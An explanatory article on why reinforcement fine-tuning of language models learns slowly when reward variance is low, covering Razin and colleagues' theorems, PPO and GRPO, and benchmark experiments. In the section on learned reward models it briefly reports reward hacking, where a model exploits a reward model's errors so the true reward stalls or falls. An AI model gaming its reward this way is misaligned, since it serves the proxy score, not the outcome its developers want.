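# Vanishing gradients in reinforcement fine-tuning when reward variance is low

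## Background: how a language model learns from rewards

In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), a language model produces outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-scoring outputs more likely. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved that a model learns almost nothing from an input when its likely outputs all earn nearly the same reward, even if that reward is poor. The work came out of Apple in October 2023, and the group presented it at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2024.

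The gradient is the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. When the gradient for an input vanishes, its length is close to zero, so training on that input barely changes the parameters.

### From scores to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

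softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 thus get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. No probability reaches zero, but it can come very close. A token that scores 14 points below the top token has less than a millionth of the top token's probability.

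The probability of a whole output y given an input x, written p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If each token has a probability of one half, an output of twenty tokens has a probability of about one in a million.

### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from pairs of inputs and desirable outputs, and trains the model to imitate them. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one input is

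L(x) = E[−log p(y|x)], with y drawn from the example outputs.

The loss is large when the model assigns low probability to a desired output. The method is simple, but good examples cost money, and some goals, such as less toxic text, are hard to express as a set of example answers.

RFT needs no example outputs. It needs a reward function r(x,y), and it maximises the expected reward

V(x) = E[r(x,y)], with y drawn from the model itself.

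In SFT somebody else supplies the good output y, but in RFT the model has to produce it itself.

The reward may be a formula, such as ROUGE, which measures how much an output overlaps with a reference text. It may also come from a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. Training with this kind of reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the usual sequence as SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against that model. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer process today, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

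SFT comes first because a model that has only been pretrained continues text instead of answering. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fully trained model, answered in two sentences.

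### The policy gradient

Training changes the probability of each output but not its reward. The gradient of V(x) is therefore the sum, over all possible outputs, of each output's reward times the gradient of its probability.

A standard identity replaces the gradient of p with p times the gradient of log p. The sum then becomes an average over the model's own outputs, and an average is something one can estimate by sampling. The other step uses the fact that probabilities always add up to one: whatever some outputs gain, others lose, so subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the gradient unchanged. With the average reward V(x) as the constant, the result is

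∇V(x) = E[(r(x,y) − V(x)) · ∇log p(y|x)]

Training pushes the log-probability of each output up or down in proportion to its reward minus the average reward, weighted by the probability that the model gives that output. This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model's rule for choosing outputs. The difference r(x,y) − V(x) is the output's advantage.

The reward standard deviation of an input is the typical size of that advantage, computed as the square root of the mean squared advantage over the model's outputs. If it is zero, every output the model can give earns the average reward, so every bracket in the formula is zero, and so is the gradient. The next section proves what happens when the standard deviation is small but not zero.

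In practice, researchers use refinements of this formula. Two of them, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), still use the reward minus its average. PPO, the algorithm used in the 2023 experiments, compares each output's probability before and after an update and clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to change the model a lot at once. It usually estimates the average reward with a second network, called the critic. GRPO, which came into use in 2024, drops the critic (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). It samples several outputs for the same input and subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, usually dividing by the group's standard deviation as well.

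### A one-in-a-million output

Suppose nearly every output a model gives for some input earns a reward of 0.1, but one output, with a probability of one in a million, earns 0.9. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each complete output has a single score, as if it were one token. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for this case with respect to an output's score, which is the output's probability times its advantage.

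The better output has an advantage of almost 0.8, which is large. Multiplied by one in a million, it comes to 0.0000008. The poor outputs have nearly all the probability, but they also set the average, so their advantage is close to nothing, and their pushes add up to −0.0000008. Compare an input on which the same model gives outputs worth 0.1 and 0.9 equally often:

| | Good output is one in a million | Good and poor equally likely |
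|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.1000008 | 0.5 |
| Push on the outputs worth 0.9 | +0.0000008 | +0.2 |
| Push on the outputs worth 0.1, taken together | −0.0000008 | −0.2 |
| Reward standard deviation | 0.0008 | 0.4 |

The pushes differ by a factor of 250,000, although the first input has far more room for improvement. The same cancellation occurs without subtracting the average. Each poor output then gets an upward push for its reward of 0.1, but an equal rise in all scores doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

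This doesn't depend on how low the common reward is. If all the likely outputs had earned −0.5 and the rare one 0.3, every push would be unchanged.

If someone writes the good output as an SFT example for this input, the push on its score is one minus its probability, or 0.999999. That is more than a million times the push from RFT, which is the basic reason for trying SFT as a remedy.

Real rewards are seldom this uniform, but a small spread among the poor outputs does not help much. If half of them earned 0.09 and half 0.11, the pushes away from the first half and towards the second would be about 0.005, roughly six thousand times the push towards the good output. The model would slowly learn to prefer the slightly better of the poor outputs.

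Razin and colleagues expect such inputs in two situations. The first is when fine-tuning tries to reverse something the model already does. For example, if a model answers a certain kind of question rudely and is rewarded for politeness, its rude replies all get the same low reward however they are worded, and polite replies are too improbable to add much variance. The second is when the task's text looks unlike the pretraining text. If the task is to answer a question about the input but the model continues the input instead, as Llama did above, it will produce many different continuations that all fail in the same way.

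### Troubles that sound alike

In deep learning, "vanishing gradients" usually refers to a problem caused by depth. Training passes the error signal backwards through a network layer by layer, and if each layer shrinks it, the early layers receive almost none. In reinforcement fine-tuning with low reward variance, the signal is already close to zero at the output, before it has passed through any layer, so the problem would occur even in a network that passes signals back without shrinking them.

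Noisy gradient estimates are a separate problem. An algorithm estimates the gradient from a small number of sampled outputs, and the estimates vary widely around the true value. When practitioners complain of high variance in policy gradient methods, they generally mean this variation. It is easy to confuse with the variance of the reward, which causes problems when it is too low. Sampling more outputs makes the estimates less noisy, but it doesn't help with an input whose expected gradient (the gradient averaged over all outputs the model could give) is itself close to zero. Razin and colleagues point out that a more accurate estimate of such a small gradient is unlikely to be useful.

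Vanishing gradients are hardest to distinguish from failure of exploration, where the model never samples a good output and so never receives the reward for it. In the example above, a run that samples ten outputs each time the input comes up would need about 100,000 visits, on average, to see the good output once. The estimated gradient would be large on that visit and zero on the others, and the average over all of them is the tiny number in the table. The two problems therefore occur together in an ordinary training run, and one can't distinguish them by watching the reward. They can be separated on tasks with few possible outputs, where one can score every output and compute the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. Razin and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, and learning was still very slow.

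### What was known before 2023

Reinforcement learning theorists already knew that softmax policies can stall during training. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) noted that a softmax policy has a gradient close to zero whenever it puts almost all its probability on a single action. They proved that training still eventually reaches the best policy if the problem is small enough to give every choice its own parameter, but they could not say how long this takes.

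Learning can take a very long time. Mei and colleagues showed that the shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps, with a constant that depends on how small the probability of the best action becomes during training. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, also from 2020, Mei, Xiao and a partly different group proved that from some starting points, the time needed to escape a poor action is at least inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best one. This holds even with exact gradients, so neither noise nor exploration causes the delay.

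*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how a policy gets into this position. Suppose three actions are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Both good actions are worth well above the average, but the one worth 0.9 is five times as probable as the best one, so its score rises more than four times as fast. The policy soon chooses it almost every time. By then the best action has little probability and its score barely rises, and ordinary policy gradient needs over 7,000 steps to escape.

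A nearly deterministic policy has a small reward standard deviation because nearly all its outputs are the same. Razin and colleagues therefore treat the older finding as a special case of their own. They say it rarely matters for language models, whose output distributions are not nearly deterministic "barring extreme cases". They don't measure this, but it is plausible for longer text. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.95 at every step, it produces the 100-token output made up of those tokens only about 0.6% of the time. The argument is much weaker for outputs of one or two tokens, such as a label or a number.

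They added the case of a model that spreads its probability over many different outputs that earn the same reward. Even this case has a small precedent. In a remark in their first 2020 paper, Mei and colleagues consider three actions with rewards of 5, 4 and 4, where the probability is split almost evenly between the two worse actions. They find that the gradient shrinks along with the probability of the best action. They used the example to show that one of their bounds could not be improved, and did not relate the gradient to the spread of the rewards.

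Agarwal and colleagues had also found a separate cause of vanishing gradients. When a reward comes only at the end of a long chain of correct actions, the gradient can shrink exponentially with the length of the chain. Razin and colleagues set this aside because RFT treats a whole output as one action, so there is no chain. But that depends partly on how an action is defined. As they mention in a footnote on PPO, each token can equally be treated as an action, with a reward of zero until the last. A long output then looks much more like the chain that Agarwal and colleagues described.

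## What the mathematics proves

The main theorem of Razin and colleagues covers inputs whose rewards vary only a little. For rewards between −1 and 1, it puts a ceiling on the length of the expected gradient:

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3)

STD is the reward standard deviation of the input x under the current model, and L is the length of the output in tokens. The factor γ is the largest possible ratio between the size of the change in the network's next-token scores and the size of the small parameter step that causes it, over all output positions and all possible preceding text. Formally, it is the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters.

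The average reward V(x) does not appear on the right-hand side, so a poor average does not raise the ceiling.

### The proof

Even when the standard deviation is small, a few outputs can have rewards far from the average. The proof therefore splits the outputs into those whose reward is within a chosen distance c of the average and those whose reward is further away.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits the total probability of the distant outputs, those whose reward differs from the average by more than c, to STD²/c². With a standard deviation of 0.01 and c = 0.1, their total probability is at most 1%. The proof replaces the reward of each distant output with the average reward, which changes it by at most 2. The gradient of an output's log-probability has norm at most 2Lγ, because each of its L tokens contributes at most 2γ. The replacement therefore changes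 the expected gradient by at most 4Lγ · STD²/c².

Every reward now lies within c of the original average, so choosing a token at any position changes the expected reward by at most 2c. Softmax weights these changes by the token probabilities, which add up to one, so each position contributes at most 2γc to the gradient. All L positions together contribute at most 2Lγc.

The sum of the two parts is

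4Lγ · STD²/c² + 2Lγc

A smaller c reduces the second term but increases the first. Setting c = STD^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to STD^(2/3), and their sum is the ceiling in the theorem. The optimal c would lower the constant from 6 to about 4.8 without changing the power of STD.

### A tighter bound

A shorter argument gives a stronger result. In the policy gradient formula, ∇V(x) is the average of each output's advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The second factor is never longer than 2Lγ, so the expected gradient is at most 2Lγ times the average size of the advantage. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the standard deviation. Hence

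‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 2 · L · γ · STD

Since rewards between −1 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 1, this bound is always at least three times lower than the original one. At a standard deviation of 0.001, it is 30 times lower. The gradient's norm is at most 2Lγ however much the rewards vary. The original theorem improves on that limit only when the standard deviation is below about 0.19, while the tighter bound improves on it whenever the standard deviation is below 1.

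No general bound can use a power of the reward's standard deviation higher than the first. For example, if two equally likely outputs have rewards of 0.09 and 0.11, and each has its own score, then L and γ are both 1. The standard deviation is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 and the gradient's length is about 0.007. Halving the gap between the rewards halves all three numbers, so a bound with a higher power would fall below the gradient's length once the gap was small enough.

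The gradient shrinks faster when rewards are 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The expected gradient is the variance, p(1−p), times the difference between the average gradient of the log-probability over correct outputs and the average over wrong ones. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives this decomposition for GRPO, where the factor is √(p(1−p)) instead of p(1−p) because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The paper gives an upper bound of 2BT√(p(1−p)) on the size of the GRPO gradient, where T is the output length and B is the largest size that the gradient of any token's log-probability can have.

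*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses a version of GRPO without the division and finds that the expected squared length of the gradient is proportional to p(1−p). This quantity includes the noise in gradients estimated from samples, so it shrinks more slowly than the square of the expected gradient. Both results favour inputs that the model gets right about half the time, and both papers use them to justify choosing such inputs for training.

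These ceilings force the gradient to be small when reward variance is low, but they do not guarantee a large gradient when variance is high. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that the difference between the two averages also depends on the question and the model, and it can be zero. Suppose an output consists of two coin flips, the reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, and the model can adjust the bias of each coin but cannot make the second flip depend on the first. With two fair coins, half the outputs earn 1, which gives the highest possible variance for such rewards. Yet changing the bias of either coin alone leaves the chance of a match at one half, so the gradient is zero. A language model's gradient would not be zero here, because its second token can depend on its first, but the reward variance would be the same in both cases.

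The theorem also doesn't give a threshold below which a standard deviation is too small. Any such threshold would depend on γ, which varies between networks, and on the size of the other inputs' gradients.

### PPO, Adam and supervised fine-tuning

PPO maximises a modified objective, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Razin and colleagues close the gap by bounding the difference between the two gradients:

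‖∇V_PPO(x) − ∇V(x)‖ ≤ (12Lγ/δ) · TV

Here δ is PPO's clipping parameter, which sets how far an output's probability may move before clipping begins. TV is the total variation distance between the current model and the model at the start of the PPO iteration, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities. The two gradients differ only through the outputs PPO has clipped, and the proof shows that these outputs have a total probability of at most 3·TV/δ.

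At the start of each iteration the two models are identical, so TV is zero and PPO has the same expected gradient as ordinary policy gradient. The bound loosens quickly as the models diverge during the iteration. If δ is 0.2 and TV is 0.01, the extra term is 0.6Lγ. The result therefore depends on PPO keeping the model close to its starting point during each iteration, which clipping is meant to do. A variant of PPO that penalises distance from the old model instead of clipping has a similar bound, with an extra term that is also zero at the start.

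Adam, the standard optimiser for RFT, does not solve the problem. It rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of that parameter's gradient, but it uses the gradient of the whole batch. Suppose 31 inputs in a batch have gradients of length 1 and one has a gradient of length 0.000001. For each parameter, Adam scales the contributions of all 32 inputs by the same factor, so the last input still has about a millionth of the influence of any other. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it also scales every input's contribution equally.

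This argument assumes that some other inputs have larger gradients. If every input had low reward variance, Adam would enlarge the update to its usual size, but with gradients estimated from samples, much of that update would be noise.

In RFT, an improbable good output contributes little to the gradient because its contribution is weighted by its probability. The SFT gradient lacks this factor. Suppose an input has one correct label, which earns 1, while every other label earns −1. If the model gives the correct label a probability of p, the gradient with respect to that label's logit has magnitude 2p(1−p) in RFT and 1−p in SFT. For networks in general, Razin and colleagues say only that the SFT gradient "need not vanish" while the loss is high. They do not prove a lower bound, and the network's derivatives could still make the gradient small.

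### How long learning takes

The ratio of those two pushes is 2p, so RFT starts out 50 times slower than SFT when p is 0.01 and 5,000 times slower when p is 0.0001. Razin and colleagues work out the effect on training time in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The model is linear, so it computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the input's features. The inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others, so training on one does not affect the model's answers to the rest. Initially the model misclassifies the input and assigns equal probability to all the wrong labels.

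They calculate the time until the correct label becomes the most probable one. It is at least of order 1/STD² for RFT and at most of order ln(1/STD) for SFT. Let K be the number of labels, N the number of inputs, and μ the initial gap between the score of the correct label and the score of each wrong one, which is negative. The exact times are

t_RFT = (N/2K) · [(K−1)²(e^(−μ) − 1) + 1 − e^μ − 2(K−1)μ]

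t_SFT = (N/K) · [1 − e^μ − (K−1)μ]

The term e^(−μ), which appears only in the first formula, grows in proportion to 1/p when p is small. The SFT time depends mainly on μ itself, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. With ten labels and one input, the formulas give:

| Initial probability of the correct label | Reward standard deviation | RFT time | SFT time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 42.7 | 2.2 |
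| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 4,502 | 6.4 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 450,006 | 10.6 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is about 100 training steps. Most of the time RFT takes is at the very beginning. In the second row, raising the correct label's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 takes 90% of the total. The measured time ends when the correct label is as likely as each of the other nine, at a probability of only 0.1.

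The RFT half of this result resembles an earlier bound by Mei and colleagues, in which the escape time is at least inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best action. When p is small, STD² is about 4p, so the two bounds have the same form. Razin and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and add the link to the reward standard deviation and the comparison with SFT.

The calculation also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent, without Adam. Its least realistic assumption is probably that inputs do not affect each other. All inputs to a language model share the same parameters, so training on one question may make good answers to another more likely, even if the second question's own gradient is tiny. It could equally make them less likely.

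### From a flat spot to slow training

For real networks, the 2023 theorem alone does not prove that training is slow. It limits the gradient only at the current parameters, and the gradient can be much larger at nearby ones. If the gradient grew quickly after the first few steps, low initial variance would cause only a brief delay.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out as long as γ stays bounded. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward on any input by a fixed amount is at least of order

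(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training inputs at the start of training. The key step is to limit how fast this variance can grow. To change the variance, training has to move the parameters, and it moves them slowly when the variance is low. The proof shows that the variance W grows no faster than a constant times W^(4/3), so it cannot take off before a time proportional to its initial value to the power −1/3. In the authors' terms, the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient.

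The result holds for any network that produces its tokens through softmax, even if training includes a penalty for moving away from the initial model, as RLHF usually does. The reward that has to rise can be the one used in training or a different one, such as the true quality that a reward model is supposed to measure. The same paper uses this to show that an accurate reward model can still be ineffective for training.

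This generality makes the bound much weaker than the one for linear models. Between the first two rows of the table, the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the RFT time rises by a factor of 105, but the 2025 bound guarantees that the minimum time rises only by a factor of 4.6. Using the tighter gradient bound in the same argument, without the penalty, would change the power of the variance from −1/3 to −1/2 and increase the guaranteed factor to 10. The bound contains a factor of 1/L², which reduces the guaranteed minimum time by a factor of 10,000 for an output of 100 tokens. The bound shows how training time scales with variance, but it is of little use for predicting how long an actual run will take.

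The bound depends on the average variance over all training inputs, so it does little to rule out the possibility raised above, that a low-variance input improves because the model is learning from others. It also depends on the largest value that γ reaches during training. Razin and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that a sharp rise in γ could in theory offset low variance, though they saw no sign of this in their experiments.

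### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an input whose outputs differ only slightly in reward still gets a full-sized signal. If four outputs in a group of eight earn 0.09 and four earn 0.11, subtracting the mean leaves advantages of −0.01 and +0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 turns these into −1 and +1, the same advantages that rewards of 0 and 1 would produce.

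Whether this helps depends on whether the slight differences in reward are meaningful. Razin and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that multiplying all rewards by a constant would amplify the noise in the estimated gradient along with the signal. Dividing by a very small standard deviation carries the same risk.

Division can do nothing for a zero-variance group, in which all the outputs earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero divided by zero, and the standard convention, which Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, also follow, is to set it to zero. For rewards of 0 and 1, Mahrooghi and colleagues give the probability that a group of G outputs has zero variance:

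p^G + (1−p)^G

The first term is the chance that all the outputs are correct, in which case the model has little left to learn from the input. The second is the chance that all are wrong. For p = 0.01 and a group of eight, the total is about 92%, nearly all of it from the second term. Doubling the group to 16 only lowers the total to 85%. For p = 0.0001 and a group of eight, the total is 99.9%.

The occasional mixed group, with both correct and incorrect outputs, does not make up for this. When correct outputs are rare, a mixed group of eight almost always contains exactly one. Subtracting the mean reward gives that output an advantage of 0.875, and dividing by the standard deviation triples it to about 2.6. But if each output is correct with probability p, such a group occurs only about once in every 1/(8p) groups, so the average update toward the correct output still shrinks in proportion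 to p. The factor √(p(1−p)) in the analysis by Mahrooghi and colleagues suggests a slower decline because it assumes the exact mean and standard deviation. These can't be estimated from a group of eight when nearly every group contains no correct output.

Zero-variance groups can make up most of a training run. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software and found that up to 80% of inputs gave no gradient signal. These included inputs that the models already answered correctly every time.

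## Measurements on benchmarks and in controlled experiments

Vanishing gradients matter in practice only if many inputs have both low reward variance and poor rewards. Razin and colleagues measured how common such inputs are in seven datasets from GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks for RFT. They trained two models that are small by current standards, GPT-2 on the dialogue and film review datasets and T5-base on the other five.

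On each dataset, RFT was run using PPO with Adam, and SFT was run separately on the reference answers. Before and after training, ten outputs were sampled for each of 5,000 random training inputs per dataset to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the reward.

### Seven text-generation tasks

In NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, many inputs had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. The problem was worst in NarrativeQA and ToTTo, whose text looks least like pretraining text. A NarrativeQA input is a question joined to a passage, and a ToTTo input is a table to describe in one sentence. The researchers read the outputs and found that the pretrained model often just continued the input, producing text that receives about the same low reward each time.

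The table gives the average reward on the training inputs. The last two columns give the correlation, across inputs, between the initial reward standard deviation and the size of the change in average reward.

| Dataset | Task | Before | After RFT | After SFT | Correlation, RFT | Correlation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Answering questions | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
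| ToTTo | Describing tables | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| CommonGen | Making sentences from given words | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Summarising news | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| IWSLT 2017 | Translation | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DailyDialog | Dialogue | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | Continuing film reviews positively | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

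RFT did slightly better than SFT on the last three datasets but much worse on NarrativeQA and ToTTo. On NarrativeQA, SFT more than quadrupled the reward, while RFT did not increase it.

To compare datasets, the group took the 10th percentile of the reward standard deviation across each dataset's inputs, excluding inputs whose average reward was already above 0.9. The lower this value, the worse RFT did relative to SFT. The pattern was similar at the 1st, 5th and 15th percentiles, and when they replaced PPO with NLPO, a variant designed for language. But it is based on only seven datasets, whose rewards come from four different metrics, so a reward gap of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing on each.

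The correlations support the theory less strongly than the rewards do. On IMDB they are equal because most low-variance inputs already had high rewards, which neither method changed much. On NarrativeQA they are 0.48 for RFT and 0.05 for SFT, but part of the 0.48 may be noise. Even if training changed nothing, two separate averages of ten outputs would typically differ by about 0.45 standard deviations, so high-variance inputs would appear to change more. This noise would matter far less for SFT because it changed the rewards so much. The measure also ignores whether rewards rose or fell, and on NarrativeQA the average reward did not rise.

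None of this shows that low variance caused the poor results, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Their main worry is that PPO may never have sampled a good output. SFT also had an advantage unrelated to variance, because it trained on the reference answers, and six of the seven rewards measure overlap with those answers. Reference answers probably help most when the model doesn't yet do the task, which is also when low variance is common.

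### Exact gradients on small classifiers

To rule out poor sampling, the group turned to classification, where the labels are few enough to compute exact gradients. They used three combinations of model and data:

- a small fully connected network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST
- ResNet18, an image network, on 10,000 pictures from CIFAR10
- BERT-mini, a small language model, on STS-B, which consists of sentence pairs with similarity scores, rounded here to six values.

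Each model was first trained from scratch to accept several labels for every input, five for an image and three for a sentence pair, most of them random. The model learned to divide its probability roughly equally among each input's labels. Fine-tuning then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for every other label.

For 90% of the inputs, the rewarded label was one the model had learned in pretraining, so the reward standard deviation started at about 0.8 or more. For the other 10%, the researchers chose a label the model had not learned, so it gave nearly all its probability to labels with a reward of −1, and the standard deviation was close to zero.

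RFT learned the first group easily but failed to reach a high reward on the second, even after 5,000 passes through the data. SFT quickly reached the maximum on both. Changing the learning rate made no noticeable difference, and replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent made RFT's failure worse. RFT had exact gradients, so neither noise nor a failure to sample the right label can explain the result.

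In a second version, wrong labels on the low-variance inputs earned 0.5 instead of −1, so these inputs started with an average reward of 0.5. RFT still stalled, which fits the theorem because the theorem does not involve the average reward. However, the change also reduced the gap in reward between right and wrong labels from 2 to 0.5, which makes the gradient four times smaller at the same probabilities. Raising all the rewards by the same amount would be a cleaner test, though the exact gradient would then be unchanged by construction.

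These experiments settle the question of sampling, but they provide less evidence about whether learning on some inputs can help a model learn on others whose gradients vanish. The models did share parameters across inputs, unlike the linear model in the previous section. But the researchers chose the fine-tuning labels at random, so learning the right label for one picture didn't help predict the label for another. Inputs in a language task usually have more in common, so a model that learns to answer some NarrativeQA questions instead of continuing the passage may start answering others too. The NarrativeQA result suggests that this did not happen, at least with PPO and a model as small as T5-base.

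### Learned reward models

The 2023 experiments did not use rewards learned from human preferences. Razin and colleagues studied such rewards in the 2025 paper, asking whether a more accurate reward model trains a language model faster. Accuracy here means the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. Because accuracy depends only on order, a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving all the likely outputs almost the same score.

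The experiments used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) to train Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on inputs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. RLOO samples several outputs per input and subtracts the average reward of the others from each output's reward. Unlike GRPO, it does not usually divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Human ratings would have been expensive, so another reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward.

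The group trained five reward models on different mixtures of Pythia's own outputs and UltraFeedback's. They also made an artificial sixth model that kept the true reward's ranking but reduced the differences in reward between outputs. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing variances. The five trained models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's outputs correctly. The artificial model ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.111, and training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models did.

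After one pass through the training inputs, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in the true reward. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain better, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy on Pythia's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28 with the true gain. This does not mean that accuracy is harmful, because the paper's rank correlations imply that these figures compare only six reward models, one of which was built to be perfectly accurate but make training slow. The researchers also note that the relationship between accuracy and reward gain can differ with another set of reward models.

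For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training on a learned reward model, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could even fall, because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's errors (reward hacking). Training with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less drift from the initial model.

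The best reward model also depends on the language model, because variance depends on how far apart the reward model scores the outputs that a particular language model is likely to give. The group tested four public reward models on several models from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families, and no single reward model gave the largest true gain for all of them. RM-Gemma-2B, which scored lowest of the four on a standard accuracy benchmark, produced the highest variance with every language model. It also produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these did not carry over to the true reward. High variance speeds up training towards outputs that the reward model scores highly, even when those scores are wrong.

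Even with a perfect reward, high initial variance does not guarantee fast progress to the best output. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simple softmax model in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their example, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and the rest earn −1, and the mediocre output starts out more likely than the best. Training gets stuck on the mediocre output, as in Mei and Osband's three-action example, and the reward variance collapses. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 as well, training moves directly toward the best output.

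Suppose the best output starts with a probability of 0.01 and the mediocre one with 0.1. The initial reward variance is 0.32 under the correct reward and 0.04 under the faulty one, yet the faulty reward leads to the best output sooner. Initial variance therefore helps predict how fast training can begin, but is much less useful for predicting where it will get stuck. The 2025 correlations were measured after a single pass, so they concern the beginning of training.

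Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding an output only when it followed both could then work better. In some cases, though, the model learned both instructions from half rewards, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

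A modified version of the accuracy measure ignores a ranking error if every output that should have ranked lower scores below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to favour those outputs anyway. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. Its correlation with that gain still never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so choosing a reward model without running the training remains difficult.

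### Zero-variance groups in GRPO

Zero-variance groups are easy to count when a program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with eight outputs per group. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8% produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

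Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) got similar figures in *Where Groups Split*, also with groups of eight. On mathematics problems, 54.2% of groups had zero variance with Qwen3-1.7B and 46.6% with Qwen3-4B. On logic puzzles, the shares were 62.8% and 57.2%.

Yu and colleagues combine groups with every answer correct, which need no gradient, and groups with every answer wrong, which do need one, and don't report the two separately. Only the all-wrong groups resemble what Razin and colleagues described in 2023. Yu and colleagues treat the rising combined share as increasing waste in training, but it would also rise if the model were solving more problems.

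Evidence from other runs suggests that groups with almost all correct answers and groups with no correct answers are both common. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) describes runs in which most groups become almost entirely correct as GRPO improves the model. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that 16 attempts with GRPO produced at least one correct answer for only about 35% of a set of hard problems.

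In the figures from Ellison and colleagues, the larger model had fewer zero-variance groups overall than the smaller one. It was also more accurate, so it should have had more groups with every answer correct. If so, the drop must have come from groups with every answer wrong. On the mathematics problems, these all-wrong groups would have made up at least 7.6% of the smaller model's total, and probably a good deal more.

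The overall share is therefore a poor measure of how well a run is going. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), a study of training models to reason more briefly, found that the share stayed below 35% in stable runs. In runs that collapsed, it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell. Passing 50% may be a useful warning sign in that setting, but the run on MATH was already above 50% in its early stage.

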